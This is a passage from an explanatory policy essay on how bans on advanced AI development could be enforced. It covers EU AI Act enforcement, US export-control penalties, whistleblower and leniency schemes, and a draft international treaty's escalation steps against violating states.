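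Inspectors would have to infer the rest from what researchers publish, where they work and whom they meet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Under a research ban, though, scientists who obeyed would also stop publishing, so silence would not distinguish them from those working in secret. Interviews might help, but a researcher can keep an idea entirely in their head or in a private notebook.

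The objections on grounds of liberty are serious. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to very large projects partly to prevent government overreach, and because governments could abuse better lie detectors, they don't recommend developing them. A ban that covered small experiments would subject universities and people working at home to inspection, and in the United States it might be unconstitutional. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the constitutional question remained unsettled.

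Supporters can reply that governments already keep nuclear weapon designs secret, and that a ban might affect only a few thousand specialists. But a bomb design has few peaceful uses, whereas a better training method might improve a medical model as much as a dangerous one. MIRI's draft tries to separate the two by permitting narrow applications, though inspectors probably couldn't do this in advance. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation, which an official would probably have approved as a narrow application.

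## From detection to punishment

In 2015 officials in Shandong caught a factory that had made the banned gas CFC-11, yet other producers in eastern China kept making it for at least two more years. Catching one violator deters the others only if an authority has the legal power to act, enough staff to build a case and the will to pursue it. Hardly any of this was in place when the European Union's first prohibitions on AI took effect.

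### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited emotion recognition at work, along with AI systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them unfairly. But the rules for enforcing these prohibitions did not apply until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). For 18 months, an employer that used AI to read its workers' emotions was breaking the law, but the Act gave regulators no working means to stop it. A data protection authority might have acted under older privacy law, as Italy's did against ChatGPT.

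National governments were late too. Each of the 27 member states had to appoint its authorities and name a contact point by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of them. Some governments may have chosen an authority that wasn't on the list, but the Commission confirmed in May that the appointments were unfinished. When it asked governments whether the prohibitions needed changing, they answered that they had too little practical experience to tell.

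The maximum fine for breaking a prohibition is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €3.5 billion for a prohibited practice. For small firms, though, the Act applies the lower of the two figures. A start-up with sales of €1 million risks at most €70,000. If its profit is 30% of sales, or €300,000, it would keep most of that profit even if the authorities were certain to fine it.

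This weakness could matter for the newest prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. A small developer can make such an app, and would lose more from an order to withdraw it than from the fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks having to stop using a system could hurt businesses in general more than a single payment. A production ban would depend even more on such orders, since a fine can't undo the training of a dangerous model.

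On the first day of the new ban, the Commission used an older law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In January it had used the same law to investigate the social network X over sexual images made with its Grok tool. The older law is useful because it covers the app stores and search engines through which a small foreign developer finds customers. The Commission's guidelines on the new ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

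The Commission first acted under the AI Act itself in late August 2026, when it sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI companies. These companies had not published the required summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A separate set of requests asked developers about the safety and security of their models. All of these requests concern the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, not the prohibited uses. Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have fined anyone under the Act so far. Four months is a short time to investigate a company and hear its defence, so the lack of fines is not yet strong evidence of how strict the regulators will be.

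The Commission's AI Office has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to supervise a handful of frontier developers, but national authorities have to enforce the prohibitions against nearly everyone else, including any employer that might monitor its workers' moods. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) warns that enforcement by these authorities will work only if governments give them adequate resources.

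The Commission may also hesitate to fine American companies. After it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms and said it would pay "a very big price". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. She is probably right that early cases matter more than later ones. In the example of the ten firms and the overstretched agency, each firm's choice depended on what it expected the others to get away with.

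### American export penalties

The United States has enforced export controls for decades, and its penalties have recently grown much larger. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts penalties from its cases, across all controlled exports, at about $324 million in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the twelve months to May 2026 for illegally sending semiconductor technology to China.

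Two American companies account for at least four-fifths of the $420 million. Applied Materials was fined $252 million for shipping $126 million worth of its chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay the bureau $95 million after its employees passed chip design technology to a Chinese university linked to nuclear weapons research. Neither case was about smuggled AI chips. A large company with an American address and years of internal records is much easier to fine than a broker who works through shell companies.

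The Applied Materials penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. Whether a fine of that size deters a seller depends on how much the seller earns and how likely punishment is. Suppose the seller makes a 30% profit on the sale. On $126 million of goods it gains $37.8 million and risks a $252 million fine, so it can expect to profit from breaking the law unless it thinks the chance of punishment is above 15% (37.8 ÷ 252).

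Other assumptions change this result:

| Situation | Chance of punishment needed to deter the sale |
|---|---|
| Profit of 30%, fine of twice the sale's value | 15% |
| The same, but the fine comes four years later and the seller can earn 10% a year on its money | 22% |
| Profit of 50%, fine paid at once | 25% |
| Profit of 30%, but the seller is a shell company that can pay only a quarter of the sale's value | No chance is high enough |

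The delay in the second row is realistic because, according to Gerut, most of these investigations take years. The last row may describe much of the chip smuggling trade.

Nobody knows the real chance of punishment. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the chips smuggled to China. That is well above 15%, but detection often doesn't lead to punishment. If authorities punished the sellers in half of the detected cases, the chance would be 12.5%, slightly too low even in the first row.

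The bureau has few people to raise that chance. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers across 73 countries, an average of 25 per country, covering every type of controlled product. In a CyberScoop opinion article, *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), the analyst Jack Burnham puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025, less than half the fine that Applied Materials paid. Congress has since approved an extra $44 million for the bureau. The administration has requested a total of $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce, according to Gerut. Investigators who start next year may not produce many indictments before 2030.

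### Twenty years in prison and the "corporate death penalty"

If raising the chance of punishment is slow and expensive, a government can make the punishment harsher instead, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. People who violate its prohibitions, or try to, would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains that a court would force the company to dissolve, cancel its charter and end its business for good.

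In theory, almost any chance of such a punishment should deter a profitable company, but courts seldom impose the maximum. The defendants in the Supermicro case face up to 20 years in prison under existing law. In fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months in prison, an average of about three and a half years per conviction. The average is only a rough guide, since some of those convicted were companies and many of the cases involved guns, drones or money laundering.

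Dissolving a large company is harder still. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Since then, federal prosecutors have often preferred to settle with large companies. A prosecutor who wanted to dissolve a leading AI developer would have to consider its shareholders and the businesses that run on its models. Somebody would have to take charge of the model weights, and nothing would prevent the researchers from joining a competitor.

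If firms expect prosecutors and courts to hold back from the harshest penalty, a smaller one can deter them more. Suppose dissolution would cost a company's owners $500 billion, but they think courts would order it for only 1% of proven violations. Their expected loss per proven violation is $5 billion. If they think courts would impose a $20 billion fine half the time, their expected loss is $10 billion.

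The threat of dissolution also can't deter a firm that would have to close if it obeyed the ban, like the honest firm in the two-firm market. The threat of prison could still deter the people who run it. A long maximum sentence is useful even if few people serve it, because it gives a junior participant a strong reason to plead guilty and testify against the organisers.

Very severe penalties may also discourage companies from reporting their own violations. A company that found a forbidden trait in a finished model would already have broken the bill's ban, and some managers would keep quiet if reporting it could mean dissolution and prison. A firm that has already committed the worst offence also risks no further punishment by continuing.

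### Whistleblowers and confessions

Rewards and leniency can persuade people to share information they would otherwise withhold. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets people who work with AI providers report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Its complaints tool for everyone else requires a name and proof of identity. The AI Office doesn't pay for reports made through either tool, whereas the American financial regulator pays informants a share of the penalties.

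Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees had exposed 41% of those in health care, but only 14% in other industries. Health care workers can often claim part of what the government recovers from a company that overcharged it. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

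The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement relies on protecting whistleblowers instead. Governments would have to offer them and their families asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not bind anyone who reported a violation. A country that mistreated an informant would be in breach of the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered adding payments but thought they might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. That worry is reasonable when someone reports on a government laboratory, but it hardly applies to an engineer reporting a private company to their own government.

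Leniency for companies has a longer record in competition law. A price-fixing cartel is a secret agreement among competitors, so any member can expose the others. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has guaranteed immunity to the first member that confesses before an investigation starts. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The European Commission has a similar policy. In 2016 it fined truck makers €2.9 billion for 14 years of collusion. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

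The economist Nathan Miller studied two decades of American cartel cases and found that discoveries rose right after the 1993 change, then fell below their earlier level. He interpreted this as the policy first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones. The fall could also mean that the remaining cartels got better at hiding, since nobody can count undetected ones. But the initial rise is hard to explain without the policy.

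Leniency might work less well for a forbidden training run, because one company can carry it out alone. But the company would still need suppliers of chips, a building and electricity, and often a cloud provider. If the first of these partners to confess escaped punishment, the developer would have to trust all of them to keep quiet. A government could offer similar terms to a developer that found a forbidden ability in its own model, if the developer reported it at once and gave up the model. Otherwise a company could confess and keep what it had gained. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill mentions no such leniency.

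### Punishing a state

No court can send a government to prison, so the institute's draft relies on a series of diplomatic and military steps:

1. A state that suspects another of cheating notifies it, along with the agreement's executive council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation isn't good enough, the complaining state can ask the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the accused state has 24 hours to let inspectors in.
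3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state that takes them must say publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop.
5. The council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a state that went too far.

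Scher and colleagues meant these deadlines to be fast, and they are faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which gives an accused state ten days to reply. But the explanation and the wait for inspectors could take six days. In that time, at the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could do about five times the computation that the draft's strict limit allows. The council could call an inspection sooner if it already had strong evidence. Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, so they would be more useful against a country building up a chip industry than against one in the middle of a training run.

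The United States and China could each block most of these steps, because both would sit on the council, which decides by consensus. Either could refuse to approve an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had cheated, so the agreement would be strongest against the countries least able to resist it anyway. The drafters accepted these vetoes because they doubted that either country would join on other terms.

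But neither country could veto a Protective Action. The draft lets any member act on "credible evidence" without waiting for the council, if the action is necessary and proportionate. So if China blocked an inspection, the United States could still attack the suspected site and then block any ruling that the attack was wrong. China could do the same to the United States. The formal process for a dispute between the two most powerful members could easily end with one of them deciding alone whether to use force.

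To limit the danger, the draft allows force only as a last resort and forbids using it as an excuse to take territory or change a government. Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured action. But the country under attack might be a non-party that had promised nothing, or a member that considered the evidence false. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An unauthorised training run the size of the one behind gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can already download, could therefore be grounds for an attack, although the attacker would still have to argue that force was proportionate.

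Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. These attacks show that governments will use force to stop a technology they fear. But after the bombing, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and suspended cooperation with the nuclear inspectors. An attack on a data centre might likewise destroy its chips but end any chance of finding the country's other chips. A country with nuclear weapons could respond far more dangerously than Iran did.

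The case for including force is that some governments may see superintelligence as a prize and not fear it, so they might be deterred only by fear of what other countries would do. The drafters also argue that governments would use force in an emergency whatever a treaty said, so it is better to set out the conditions beforehand. This argument is more convincing for a dispute with a weak non-party than for one between the United States and China.

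### Making it pay to join

An agreement needs less punishment if countries prefer to be members. Like the ozone treaty, the institute's draft would restrict trade with non-members, so only members could buy AI chips and keep running them under supervision. A country with no frontier developer would give up little by joining and would keep its access to existing AI. Sanctions could put more pressure on countries that still refused to join.

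The threat is weaker against a country that can make its own chips. China already does, though not the best ones. Before leaving, a member would also have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. These conditions would discourage members from leaving on a whim, but they might also make a cautious government reluctant to join.

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would use American hardware exports to pressure other countries. The text published by the U.S. Senate would require the Commerce Department to stop exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands for the United States. A foreign government could regain access to the hardware by passing such laws.

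This incentive has serious flaws. Besides making AI safe, the laws would have to protect jobs, share the industry's wealth, let local communities reject data centres and prevent those centres from raising electricity bills. Few governments would accept all of that in return for chips, and it is unclear what would count as comparable, since Congress hasn't passed these laws either. The restriction would fall hardest on American allies, because China already can't buy the best chips legally. American companies could not build or upgrade AI data centres in the meantime, so Nvidia would have few lawful customers left and a strong reason to fight the bill.

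The American moratorium would also start whether or not any other country followed. A treaty can avoid this by taking effect only when certain rivals have joined. Suppose two countries each value a joint halt at 8 and a race at 4. Racing while the other halts is worth 10, and halting alone is worth 0. If each chooses separately, both race, because 10 is better than 8 and 4 is better than 0. Under a treaty that begins only when both have signed, a country that signs gets 8 if the other signs too, and otherwise 4. A country that refuses gets 4 either way, so signing never leaves a country worse off.

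Once the halt begins, a country still gets 10 from cheating and 8 from complying, so the countries need inspections and penalties. The clause also gives a government that prefers the race no reason to sign. If the leading country valued racing at 9 because it expected to win, it would not sign.

The moratorium bill cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too. It also quotes Amodei as being "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such statements are easy to make while no one else is offering to pause or slow down, but an agreement with this kind of clause would test whether the executives meant them.

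Negotiators have to choose carefully which countries must ratify a treaty before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the gases, and it took effect within 16 months of its signing. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States, China, India and North Korea. Thirty years later it still has not taken effect, because any one of the 44 can block it.

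An AI agreement could probably start with far fewer members. Besides the United States and China, it would need the places the chip industry depends on, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. China would not let Taiwan sign as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
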